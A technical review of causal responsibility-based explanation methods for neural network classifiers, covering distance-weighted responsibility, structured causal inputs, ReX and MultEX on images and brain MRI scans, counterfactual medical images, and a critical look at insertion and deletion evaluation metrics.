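In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the collision, so ordinary responsibility gives all five a score of 1. The crash has a single sufficient explanation, made up of obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Using 200 random interventions and straight-line distance, Yaacov and colleagues estimated distance-weighted scores of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66 for these three, and 0.36 and 0.38 for the other two. The estimates differ because the method moves a random selection of obstacles each time and tests only a limited number of moves.

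Yaacov and colleagues use the score to rank the obstacles in their search for an explanation. They put the obstacles back on an empty track in that order until the car crashes in the same way, then look for a smaller set among the ones they put back. A better ranking reduces the number of simulation runs, but the final set is a valid explanation even if the ranking is poor.

They tested the method in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, on 15 types of track. For each type they collected 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 10 to 14. The distance-weighted ranking consistently needed fewer simulation runs than the ordinary one, whether the budget was 50 or 100 random interventions.

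Many crashes have several sufficient explanations, so Yaacov and colleagues also scored how early each ranking covers all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The ordinary ranking averaged 0.16 across the LiteRacer settings and 0.25 across the MetaDrive settings, while the distance-weighted ranking averaged 0.33 and 0.37. The distance-weighted ranking scored higher in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and the two rankings tied to two decimal places in the other.

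This is good evidence that the new ranking works better for this search, but weaker evidence for the distance formula itself. The ordinary version could only remove obstacles, while the new one could also shift them, so some of the gain may come from the larger set of interventions. Testing a version that shifts obstacles but ignores how far they move would separate the two effects.

The score also measures what would prevent the crash, whereas the search is for what is enough to produce it. Yaacov and colleagues say this choice was mostly practical, since few random scenes lead to a crash.

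### When inputs affect one another

All the scores so far assume that we can change one input and leave the others as they are. This assumption is easy to defend for pixels. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because the same object usually produced them, but painting one pixel grey does not change the others. Chockler and colleagues rely on this difference between correlation and causation when they treat the pixels of an image as causally independent.

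The defence does not apply to every kind of input. Some image models first convert a picture into named concepts, such as "has wings" and "can fly", and classify it from those. Changing one concept may then rule out another. In tables, one column may cause another or be calculated from it. Spectra, which record how a material absorbs or scatters light at many wavelengths, are an intermediate case. A single substance often produces several peaks, so masking one can produce a spectrum that no sample would give, even though the readings don't cause one another.

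Whether impossible rows matter depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know which columns a program uses can change them one at a time, because the program accepts any row, even an impossible one. But if an applicant wants to know what would have had to be different about her, the changes must be ones that could occur together.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) addresses the applicant's question by placing a causal model of the inputs in front of a neural network. Every input is on or off, and an equation determines each one from its causes and a background factor. When we change one input, those that depend on it change too, unless we hold them at their actual values, as Halpern's 2015 definition allows. Holding inputs fixed replaces the approach used until now, which was to change the inputs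 in a witness set.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate cause, starting with single inputs, and flip it.
2. Leave open whether each other input follows its equation or stays at its actual value, and record the range of values that it could take.
3. Pass these ranges through the equations and the network to obtain a lower and an upper bound on the output.
4. If every output within the bounds preserves the decision, discard the case. If every output changes the decision, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, settle one of the open inputs each way and repeat step 3 for both cases.
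5. Skip any larger set that contains a cause already found.

Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every actual cause and, for each, the smallest number of inputs to hold fixed. An input's degree of responsibility is then 1 divided by the smallest total of members and held inputs among the causes that contain it. Strobel and colleagues instead score each cause as a whole, counting only its held inputs. A cause with two members and no held inputs therefore scores 1, although each member has a responsibility of 1/2.

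The number of combinations of causes and held inputs can reach 3ⁿ for n inputs, or about 23 trillion for 28 inputs. The algorithm still finished every test with 28 inputs within three minutes, with a median of 34.5 seconds, while brute force failed at 22 inputs and above. A third of the tests timed out at 30 inputs, and all timed out at 34. Network size made little difference. The method is therefore practical for a short table of yes/no features but not for images.

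### How much the causal model changes the answer

In one example, a network classifies a borrower as high risk. The borrower has a low income, high expenses, unsecured debt and a guarantor. If we treat the inputs as independent, no single change reverses the decision, and the causes are three pairs: income and expenses, income and unsecured debt, and expenses and unsecured debt. With the causal model, income is a cause by itself, because changing it changes other inputs. Expenses and unsecured debt are still a cause as a pair.

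The equations behind this result are doubtful. In them, high income leads to high expenses, but this borrower is an exception. The background factor keeps her an exception after the change, so raising her income lowers her expenses. Under the same equations, her cash flow then turns negative. The algorithm is exact, but errors in the equations can still make its answer wrong.

In tests on artificial data, Strobel and colleagues found that assuming that inputs are independent produced 59 per cent more causes and recovered only a third of the true ones. Of the causes it produced, 20.7 per cent matched a true cause, 74.3 per cent were larger than necessary, and 5.0 per cent were spurious.

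Strobel and colleagues use SNAP, an American food-assistance programme, as their case study. A network predicts which households' benefit decisions contain errors, so that officials can review them. The causal model has 20 yes/no inputs. Ten come from the household's records, and the programme's regulations determine the other ten. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two simpler inputs. Treating all 20 as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50. The researchers report that 14.9 per cent of the causes found this way were spurious.

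These figures come from the only 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged in the test data. The network's accuracy was 62.8 per cent, barely better than the 60.3 per cent achieved by always giving the more common answer. Strobel and colleagues reply, fairly, that they are testing the explanation of a fixed network, not its accuracy. But half of the inputs are exact functions of the others, so this example is close to the worst case for the independence assumption.

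Halpern's definition lets us hold every other input at its actual value, which gives the same row as changing the inputs independently. Any cause found by treating the inputs as independent therefore still reverses the decision under the causal model, and it can fail the definition only by including more inputs than necessary. So the count of "spurious" causes must come from a stricter test, most likely that the change reverses the decision when the other inputs follow their equations.

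For the same reason, the definition allows impossible households. It lets us add an elderly member while holding "has an elderly or disabled member" at no. When one column is calculated from others, it is safer to change only the original columns and recalculate the rest. If the original columns don't affect one another, we can then compute their ordinary responsibility without the new algorithm.

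### A graded score for uncertain models

Many causal models are neither binary nor deterministic. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* proposes Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI) for these models. Computing PCI involves testing whether the outcome would have persisted if the feature had kept its value, and whether it would have changed if the feature had been different. Both tests hold various other variables at their actual values, and PCI averages the results.

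Ordinary actual causality needs only one suitable set of variables to hold fixed. PCI instead samples many sets from a distribution that the analyst chooses, so a dependence that appears in few of them adds little to the score. For example, a match dropped beside a fuel pump starts a fire. Another match falls far from the pump but lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts a fire there. Both drops are causes, but PCI can give the second a lower score because that fire depended on a freak event.

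Like the Sobol indices, PCI uses an average where responsibility requires only "some set", but PCI still takes account of which causal routes were active. In the earlier example, where the bank never looked at Alice's credit, PCI ranks her gender above her credit. Without the held variables, the order would reverse. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the feature is an actual cause, though in practice sampling can miss a cause that only a rare set would reveal. PCI also requires much more than access to a classifier's inputs and outputs, because it needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened.

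### Choosing among the variants

The choice of measure should start with the question we want to answer. If we want to know how a program uses the values it receives, we can treat its inputs as independent, even if they are dependent in the world. Ordinary responsibility is then enough for on/off inputs. RESP suits categories and coarse bands if we can choose a sensible population, and distance-weighted responsibility suits continuous inputs that share a meaningful scale.

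We need to know how the inputs affect one another to find out what would have had to be different about a person or situation. If some inputs are merely calculated from others, we can score the original inputs and recalculate the rest. If the inputs have real causal links, the algorithm of Strobel and colleagues works for up to about 28 on/off inputs, and PCI is the better choice for numeric or uncertain models. Both methods depend on equations that need justification. If nobody can justify them, it is better to assume the inputs are independent and tell the applicant that the explanation covers the program's behaviour, not her circumstances.

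## What responsibility maps are used for in image classification

### Objects that are partly hidden

In the bus photograph, the evidence for the label is on both sides of the person. A responsibility map can assign responsibility to both sides, because the parts of a sufficient explanation don't have to be next to each other. In the four-part picture, A and B would each score 1/2 even if they were at opposite ends.

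Researchers had mostly tested explanation tools on ImageNet photographs, which show their objects clearly. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues tested them on partly covered objects. They added patches to ImageNet photographs, recorded which pixels each patch covered, and checked whether the explanation included any of those pixels. Their tool, a forerunner of ReX, averaged the results of 50 iterations and stopped dividing a block once its height or width fell below a tenth of the image's.

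In the preprint's results, more than 60 per cent of the explanations avoided the patch completely, almost 20 per cent better than RISE, the next best tool. The explanations were also smaller than those of the other tools, which may account for some of the gap, since a small explanation is less likely to touch a patch by chance. Size probably doesn't account for all of the gap, because the older tool DeepCover gave smaller explanations than RISE but overlapped the patches much more.

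Chockler and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary pictures, using a set of images in which the position of a red panda is known. They counted an explanation as successful when its overlap with the panda was more than half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7 per cent of cases, the causal tool in 72.3 per cent, a tool called Extremal in 70.7 per cent and RISE in 55.8 per cent. The causal tool therefore did better on hidden objects and only slightly worse on visible ones.

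The patch test treats any overlap between the map and the obstacle as an error. That is reasonable for a planted patch, but a network can use a real obstacle as evidence. It might partly recognise a bus from the people waiting beside it, and a correct map would then include them. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that few images come with known correct explanations, and that they may have overfitted their one choice of settings.

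### Several explanations for one label

Revealing pixels from the top of the ranking until the label appears gives only one sufficient explanation. In the four-part picture, it gives {C} and misses {A, B}. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present a tool called MultEX that looks for the others on the same map:

1. Place a circle at a random position, mask everything outside it and run the model.
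2. If the model doesn't give the original label, enlarge the circle, up to a set number of times.
3. If that fails, shrink the circle to its original size and move it towards pixels with higher average responsibility. Then try again.
4. Once the label appears, mask the whole picture and reveal the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. This removes most of the surplus.
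5. Repeat from other starting positions, then keep the largest collection of explanations that don't overlap more than the user allows.

MultEX measures overlap with the Dice coefficient. For two sets of pixels X and Y, this is 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|), which is 0 if they share no pixels and 1 if they are identical.

Listing every explanation is usually infeasible. If a label requires any two of four green parts, there are six sufficient explanations, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of parts. MultEX looks for ten explanations by default.

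Chockler and colleagues compared MultEX with SAG, an earlier tool that tries combinations of squares from a 7 by 7 grid. They allowed no overlap between explanations. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs had more than one explanation. The last two columns include only explanations that keep at least 90 per cent of the model's original confidence.

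| Model | MultEX, any confidence | MultEX, 90% of original | SAG, 90% of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ConvNext (large) | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% | 10% |

With ResNet50 and no confidence requirement, the average photograph had about 3.4 separate explanations. A single highlighted region therefore often leaves out other regions that would also have produced the label. But the figures depend heavily on the confidence requirement, especially for ConvNext, which needs few pixels to give a label but many to give it with high confidence.

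At the 90 per cent threshold, Chockler and colleagues' table shows MultEX finding more explanations than SAG only for ResNet50. They write that MultEX consistently finds more, but acknowledge in their appendix that it doesn't always. SAG also accepts regions for which the original label is not the model's first choice, but at this threshold the label was the first choice for nearly all of its explanations. MultEX's explanations were smaller, covering about 8 per cent of the image compared with 14 per cent for SAG.

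The circular search can also miss some explanations. Suppose C lies between A and B in the toy picture. Any circle that covers both A and B then covers C too, and step 4 reveals C first, so MultEX returns {C} again. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that explanations in separate pieces are hard to find this way. They report one success, on the bus photograph, but no systematic test.

Finding several explanations can expose errors that a single explanation would miss. ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX finds three sets of pixels that each produce this label. Two include part of the racket, but the third shows only part of the player's shorts. The model's confidence in the label is 25 per cent for the third set, slightly higher than the roughly 23 per cent for the other two.

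The model has evidently learned some connection between such shorts and rackets, but it may not have used the shorts to label the full photograph. The user could check further by masking only the racket. If the label stayed, the rest of the picture would be enough to produce it, and the user would have more reason to worry.

### How little of a picture a model needs

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare models instead of explaining single decisions. They measured the share of each photograph that a model needs to repeat its original label. They ran ReX on 15 models, three from each of five architectures, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, settings and random seed. Half of the photographs had known correct labels.

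Inception and ResNet are older designs, and ConvNext is a modernised ResNet. ViT and EVA are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. The first column of numbers shows the range across each architecture's three models, and the other two show the averages of their published results.

| Architecture | Share of picture needed | When the label is right | When the label is wrong |
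|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 23.4% | 26.6% |

Inception models needed almost four times as much of the picture as ConvNext and EVA models. The differences between architectures were statistically significant, as were those between models of the same architecture, except for Inception.

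Whether needing few pixels is good or bad is less clear. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small explanations may be a sign of overfitting, and they call the large models "myopic". But they also suggest that small explanations show how well a model handles unnatural pictures, since ReX can shrink an explanation only while the model still recognises heavily masked images. Size alone can't distinguish these readings, but repeating the measurement with other masking values would help, because a model that handles only one kind of blank background should then need more pixels.

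The models also seemed to use different pixels. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate model of each architecture and compared explanations for pictures that all five labelled correctly. The average Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNext and ViT. Differences in the size of the explanations account for some of the low overlap. Even if an explanation covering 5 per cent of a picture lies entirely inside one covering 22 per cent, their Dice coefficient is only 0.37. But the coefficient for EVA and Inception is well below that, so their explanations must often be in different places.

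Two models may rely on the same evidence even when ReX returns explanations in different places. A picture could have several explanations that are each sufficient for both models, and ReX may return a different one for each model. Kelly and colleagues show a seashell for which the ResNet explanation lies far from the others, and they note that the picture has at least two separate explanations. Comparing every explanation that MultEX finds would be a fairer test. Running ReX on one model with several random seeds would also show how much the location varies between runs.

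All 15 models needed more of the picture, on average, when their label was wrong. After adjusting for differences between models, Kelly and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.6 percentage points of the image's area. A smaller test on 50 images from another collection found an increase of 3.3 points. One plausible reason is that the models make more mistakes on pictures with weak or ambiguous evidence, and need more of the picture in those cases.

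Kelly and colleagues propose checking individual decisions by comparing the size of an explanation with the sizes of earlier explanations for right and wrong labels. The average difference between those two groups is small, so size alone is unlikely to identify many errors. The model's confidence is also a warning sign that takes much less computation to obtain, and they leave its relation to explanation size for later work.

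The location of the pixels may be more useful when a label is wrong. The best models labelled a grey fox "hyena". Their explanations covered the middle and rear of its body but left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. In another picture, ConvNext and EVA needed very similar pixels but gave the labels "television" and "home theater". The map can show that two models need the same evidence, but not why they label it differently.

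In 2021, Hichem Debbi applied responsibility to a network's internal filters, the small pattern detectors in its layers, instead of to pixels. This requires access to the model's internals, and also a causal model with more than two layers, because changing a filter in an early layer changes the input to later filters.

### Checking a tumour classifier against a radiologist

A medical classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons, such as having learned to recognise a particular scanner. Explanations that consistently miss the tumour are a warning sign. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) compared ReX with four other tools on a ResNet50 model that detects tumours in slices of brain MRI scans. The data came from 110 patients, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours.

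Blake and colleagues used the 1,370 slices that contain a tumour, excluding the 118 in which the model missed it. ReX, LIME, RISE and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs, while Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network. All the tools ran with their default settings, except for a budget of 2,000 mutants where applicable. LIME and ReX output a set of pixels directly. The other tools rank pixels, so the researchers revealed pixels from the highest-ranked down until the model detected a tumour.

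| Tool | Separate regions per explanation | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Blake and colleagues' own measure, the penalised Dice score, averages the Dice coefficient, the closeness of the explanation's centre to the tumour's centre, and the similarity of the two areas. If an explanation has several regions, they score each one and take the mean, which favours a tool that usually returns a single region. But ReX also leads on the ordinary Dice coefficient, so its advantage doesn't depend on the new measure. Scores for both ReX and Grad-CAM varied widely between slices, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A preprint from the same team, *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2024),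 describes ReX more cautiously as "on par with Grad-CAM".

RISE failed on the brain scans because it gives parts of an image that have no effect, such as D in the toy picture, a score equal to the share of mutants that keep the label. Its masks covered only about a tenth of each slice, and 77 per cent of the mutants kept the label, so irrelevant pixels also scored highly and many explanations highlighted the front of the head. Heavier masking might have improved RISE's result, so the experiment tests default settings as much as methods.

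Some of ReX's explanations had a straight edge that cut through the tumour, because its search used a square window and stopped once the window contained enough of the tumour to produce the label. Like the other tools, ReX sometimes highlighted an eyeball. Blake and colleagues attribute this to the model, which seems to treat eyeballs as signs of cancer.

A correct explanation can get a low score when the standard is the radiologist's outline. If a model relies on an eyeball, a correct explanation should highlight the eyeball, which is outside the outline. A correct explanation can also be much smaller than the tumour. One that lies entirely inside the tumour and covers a quarter of it has a Dice coefficient of 0.4, close to ReX's average. The score therefore depends on both the model and the tool.

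Responsibility, Shapley values and gradients measure different things, so they can give different results for the same model without any of them being wrong. Blake and colleagues argue that such differences can only come from errors in the tools, but this assumes that the tools all measure the same thing.

### Brain scans in three dimensions

In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole brain scans. To limit the number of combinations, their tool makes each cut along two randomly chosen axes instead of all three, which produces four blocks instead of eight. They applied it to a stroke classifier trained and tested on scans from 1,236 people. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on the 124 test scans.

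The explanations depended strongly on the masking value. With a value of 0, they lay close to the stroke damage. With patches from a healthy person's scan, they lay in a different part of the brain. With the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans, the tool found no usable explanation.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the healthy patches may reveal a more complex set of regions behind the model's decision. The patches may instead reflect a flaw in the data. The stroke scans appear to come from one collection and the healthy scans from another, so the model could have learned differences between scanners. The researchers aligned all the scans to one template, which reduces differences in position but not necessarily in image quality. Explanations for healthy people scanned in the same hospitals as the stroke patients would help to distinguish between these possibilities.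 For now, the paper demonstrates a method with detailed results for one patient, and the researchers plan a large evaluation.

### Explaining a "no tumour" result

Blake and colleagues left out slices without a tumour because it was unclear what would count as an explanation. The usual scores are little help for these slices. A fully masked scan is normally also labelled "no tumour", so sufficient responsibility is 0 for every pixel. Ordinary responsibility is also 0 everywhere if masking parts of a healthy scan never makes the model detect a tumour.

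The problem comes from filling the hidden pixels with a value that can't show a tumour. Halpern's general definition of an explanation depends on a chosen set of situations, for which image tools usually use masked copies of one picture. The hidden pixels could instead come from other scans, including some with tumours. An explanation of "no tumour" would then be a set of visible pixels that rules out a tumour in the rest. Chockler and Halpern (2024) argue that Halpern's definition can handle explanations of absence essentially without change.

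For example, suppose that every tumour fills at least a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and that the scan measures 256 by 256. Every such square contains at least one pixel from a grid of 144 pixels spaced 20 apart. If those pixels are all healthy, they rule out a tumour, though they make up only 0.2 per cent of the scan. But a real classifier may not work this way, so we would still have to check that it gives "no tumour" whatever realistic content fills the gaps.

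Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, built nito, a tool for explaining absence. It prepares a template in advance from the model and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. According to the ReX developers, the algorithm uses ReX explanations. Kelly and colleagues tried it on several medical datasets with solid tumours. Because the template is prepared in advance, each explanation is quick to produce, but it probably reflects the features the model uses in general more than what is special about one patient's scan.

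A more direct approach is to ask what would have to change for the model to detect a tumour. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) start with a library of scans that the model labels "tumour", each with its ReX explanation. For a new scan labelled "no tumour", their method finds the most similar scan in the library and collects the pixel values in that scan's explanation. It then shifts the pixel values in a small rectangle of the new scan step by step towards the collected values, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes.

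They tested two versions, and the one that used complete explanations did better. A complete explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the label on its own and whose masking removes the label from the full picture. In the four-part picture, {C} is a sufficient explanation but not a complete one, because masking C leaves the label in place. The complete explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}.

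The tests covered 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the models had labelled negative, whether correctly or not. Kelly and colleagues counted a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a chosen distance of the original. They measured distance in several ways, including LPIPS, which approximates how different two images look to people. The better version succeeded for 85 per cent of the brain slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67 per cent of the skin images within 0.48. Within these limits, it did better than two methods that generate the images with a second neural network. With looser limits, those methods changed more of the skin labels, but often by altering most of the picture.

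This comparison somewhat favours the new method, which makes small changes first and stops when the label flips, whereas the generators are also meant to produce realistic images. But using a second network does introduce that network's own biases into the explanation. One of the two generators produced very similar images from different patients' scans, which suggests that it had learned a single way to change the label.

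A scan changed by this method shows what the classifier would label as a tumour, which may look nothing like a real one. Kelly and colleagues intend this, because a small, medically meaningless change that flips the label exposes a weakness in the model. However, doctors should not read the changed scan as a prediction of how the patient's disease might develop. The method may also work less well for kinds of tumour that are rare in its library.

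### Whether the maps help people decide

None of these studies tested whether responsibility maps help people make better decisions. The MultEX paper cites an earlier user study, by the developers of SAG, in which people valued having several explanations and became more confident in the classification, which helps only if the classification is right. Blake and colleagues used the radiologist's outlines partly because clinicians' time is scarce and partly because people given explanations may become less vigilant or use them to confirm what they already believe. They plan to compare their score with clinicians' judgements. The 2026 study of changed scans also leaves testing its usefulness to clinicians for future work.

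A direct test would give radiologists the same scans and model outputs with and without the maps, and include enough cases where the model is wrong. If the maps help, the radiologists should reject more of the wrong labels without rejecting more of the right ones. However, a map that neatly outlines a plausible region could make a wrong label more convincing.

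## Checking a responsibility ranking against other methods

A map might persuade radiologists, or even help them, without describing the model correctly. Researchers mainly test the ranking itself in four ways. They count how many of the top-ranked pixels the model needs to give the label, track how the model's confidence changes as they add or remove pixels in ranked order, and measure how much of the explanation lies inside an outline drawn by a person. For small inputs, they also compare the scores with exact responsibility.

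### What each check measures

The size check takes any ranking and, as in the last step of ReX, reveals pixels in ranked order until the model gives the original label again. A good ranking restores the label with only a small share of the picture.

Insertion and deletion curves track the model's confidence in the label instead. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced them in 2018 together with RISE. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores pixels in batches, highest-ranked first. Their deletion test starts from the full picture and sets pixels to zero in the same order. If s₀, s₁, …, sₘ are the model's confidences before the first step and after each of m equal steps, the area under the curve is

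(1/m) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, a high area is better for insertion and a low one for deletion.

We can try this on the four-part picture, counting the confidence as 1 when the label is "bus" and 0 when it is not.

| Order of the parts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 7/8 | 3/8 |
| A, C, B, D | 5/8 | 3/8 |
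| A, B, C, D | 5/8 | 5/8 |

Insertion gives a higher score to the ranking that puts C first, because C alone is enough to produce the label. Deletion gives the same score whether C comes before or after A, because the label changes only once both are removed. Insertion therefore tests for something close to sufficient responsibility, while deletion tests whether the top of the ranking contains a small set whose removal changes the label.

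*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that we can't directly compare curves from two models whose confidence scores are calibrated differently. Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the model's confidence on the full image, which makes results easier to compare across images. An insertion score can then exceed 1, because some pixels lower the model's confidence and a good ranking puts them last.

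Overlap with a human outline measures localisation, or how well a map matches annotated objects. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness to the model. A correct map can score poorly on overlap, as with the brain scans. Without a correction, a map that always highlights the centre would score fairly well even though it doesn't depend on the model, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that benchmarks for saliency maps have long corrected for this centre bias.

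### The 2026 image benchmark

Chockler and colleagues ran ReX and competing methods on three networks: ResNet50, ConvNext and the vision transformer ViT. They used four image datasets. One was a subset of ImageNet, and another, "Photobombing", consisted of ImageNet pictures with added patches that don't change the label. The other two, VOC2012 and ECSSD, include outlines of the objects drawn by people.

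The comparison used eight other tools on ResNet50 and seven on the other networks, where the available version of LRP didn't run. LRP passes the model's output back through its layers to the pixels. LIME divides the picture into segments and fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on masked copies. KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP both estimate Shapley values, and GradientSHAP uses gradients to do so. NoiseTunnel smooths integrated gradients by adding noise to the picture. All the tools ran with default settings.

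The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet were:

| Tool | Share of picture needed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

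ReX produced the smallest explanations in all twelve combinations of network and collection, but the paper's summary figure of 3 to 5 per cent of the image holds only for ResNet50 and ConvNext. On ViT, ReX's explanations covered 14 to 22 per cent of the image, and LIME's were second smallest at 17 to 28 per cent. Grad-CAM's were the largest on ViT, at 60 to 71 per cent, although the paper lists it among the best tools for that network.

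The size check somewhat favours ReX. Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's own extraction step to every tool's ranking, because no other tool in the comparison returns a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label. All the rankings went through the same procedure, but only ReX was designed for it. Shapley values, for example, divide credit among all the pixels and may rank them well for that purpose even if the top few don't produce the label together. The result shows that ReX is good at finding small sufficient sets, which is its stated purpose.

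ReX's lead is less consistent on insertion. It had the highest score in seven of the twelve combinations, including all four on ResNet50. LIME led on ViT for every collection, with 0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet, and both LIME and Grad-CAM beat ReX on ConvNext for the Photobombing pictures. ReX can need fewer pixels than LIME on ViT and still score lower on insertion because the size check stops as soon as the label returns, while the insertion curve tracks the model's confidence until the last pixel is added. This is expected, since ReX by default uses only the label to rank pixels.

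For overlap, Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each explanation lay inside the human outline:

| Network | ReX, ECSSD | Best rival, ECSSD | ReX, VOC2012 | Best rival, VOC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 67% (Grad-CAM) | 64% | 32% (NoiseTunnel) |
| ViT | 53% | 55% (LIME) | 55% | 26% (LIME) |
| ConvNext | 57% | 68% (Grad-CAM) | 63% | 36% (NoiseTunnel) |

ReX never ranks first on ECSSD. On ResNet50 it is behind both Grad-CAM and LIME, and on ConvNext it is fourth. The paper's text mentions only LIME's slight lead on ViT, 0.73 to 0.72. Those figures appear to come from the insertion column, since the overlap column has 0.55 and 0.53.

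ReX's large lead on VOC2012 needs an explanation. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's overlap falls from 67 per cent on ECSSD to 32 per cent on VOC2012, and LIME's falls from 65 to 30 per cent, but ReX's rises slightly. The other networks show the same pattern. Smaller objects in VOC2012 could account for part of the fall. KernelSHAP's explanations cover about three quarters of each picture, so their overlap should be close to the object's share of the picture, and that overlap falls from 24 to 16 per cent. But smaller objects should make the task harder for ReX too. The researchers may have computed the overlap differently for ReX and for the other tools on VOC2012. Until somebody checks this, the ECSSD results are the safer guide.

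The patch test favours ReX more clearly. On ResNet50, 97 per cent of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other tools. KernelSHAP scored 92 per cent with explanations that cover two thirds of the picture, so 92 per cent is probably close to chance. Most of the other tools scored slightly lower, perhaps because the patches tend to lie near the object.

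Chockler and colleagues also timed the tools on the same hardware. Grad-CAM produced a map almost instantly, the other gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. Extracting the explanation brought ReX's total to about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM's to about 4. Grad-CAM is still faster, but it needs access to the network's internals. Among the tools that don't need it, ReX is one of the fastest in this comparison.

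The paper concludes that ReX is better on every measure except deletion. Its tables support this for size and for avoiding the patches, but not for insertion on ViT or overlap on ECSSD.

### The dispute over deletion curves

GradientSHAP had the lowest deletion score in eleven of the twelve combinations. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, it scored 0.10 and ReX scored 0.34. Chockler and colleagues reject the usual interpretation of this gap, that ReX's ranking is much worse. They argue that a low deletion score is possible only if the picture has one explanation or the tool finds only one, so a high score can be a sign that the map shows several.

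In one example, the responsibility map for a photograph of a starfish has four peaks, each of which yields a separate explanation. The insertion score is 0.97, which is good, but the deletion score is 0.32, because it takes many steps to remove all four peaks. The map for a photograph of a bison has only one peak, and its deletion score is 0.10.

In the toy picture, no ranking of the parts can get a deletion score below 3/8, because removing any one part leaves the label unchanged. If the label depended on C alone, the best ranking would score 1/8. The best insertion score is 7/8 in both cases. A perfect ranking can therefore have a high deletion score, so these numbers are no reason to call the starfish map worse than the bison map.

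However, the presence of several explanations in a picture can't explain why the tools' scores differ, since they all ran on the same pictures. If several explanations were enough to keep the score high, GradientSHAP's score would be high too. Chockler and colleagues therefore add that the other tools return only one explanation by design. Once the deletion test has removed that explanation, it removes the remaining pixels in a nearly random order, which breaks up the other explanations.

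Whether a tool finds one explanation or several doesn't predict its deletion score. If it did, ReX, which finds several, should score higher than the tools that return one. But with ResNet50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM, RISE and LRP all score higher than ReX, and LIME scores only 0.01 lower. On ConvNext, ReX scores lower than Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE for all four collections.

How widely a ranking scatters its pixels seems to matter more. KernelSHAP is useful here because it appears to rank pixels almost at random at its default settings. A random order has the same expected score on both curves, since a random half of the pixels is the same kind of set whether we reach it by adding or by removing. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores differ by no more than about 0.01 in any of the twelve combinations. Yet on ResNet50 and ImageNet its deletion score of 0.26 is better than those of ReX, Grad-CAM,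 LIME and RISE, the four tools that need the fewest pixels to produce the label. Removing scattered pixels probably damages the whole picture at once, whereas removing a compact region leaves the rest intact. (LRP doesn't fit this pattern, since it needs many pixels and still scores 0.36.)

Chockler and colleagues are therefore right to distrust deletion, though more because scattered rankings score well on it than because ReX finds several explanations. But scatter doesn't explain all of GradientSHAP's advantage, because its score of 0.10 is also much lower than the near-random score of 0.26. GradientSHAP seems to find the pixels whose removal lowers the model's confidence fastest, so its ranking is better than ReX's for someone who wants to identify those pixels.

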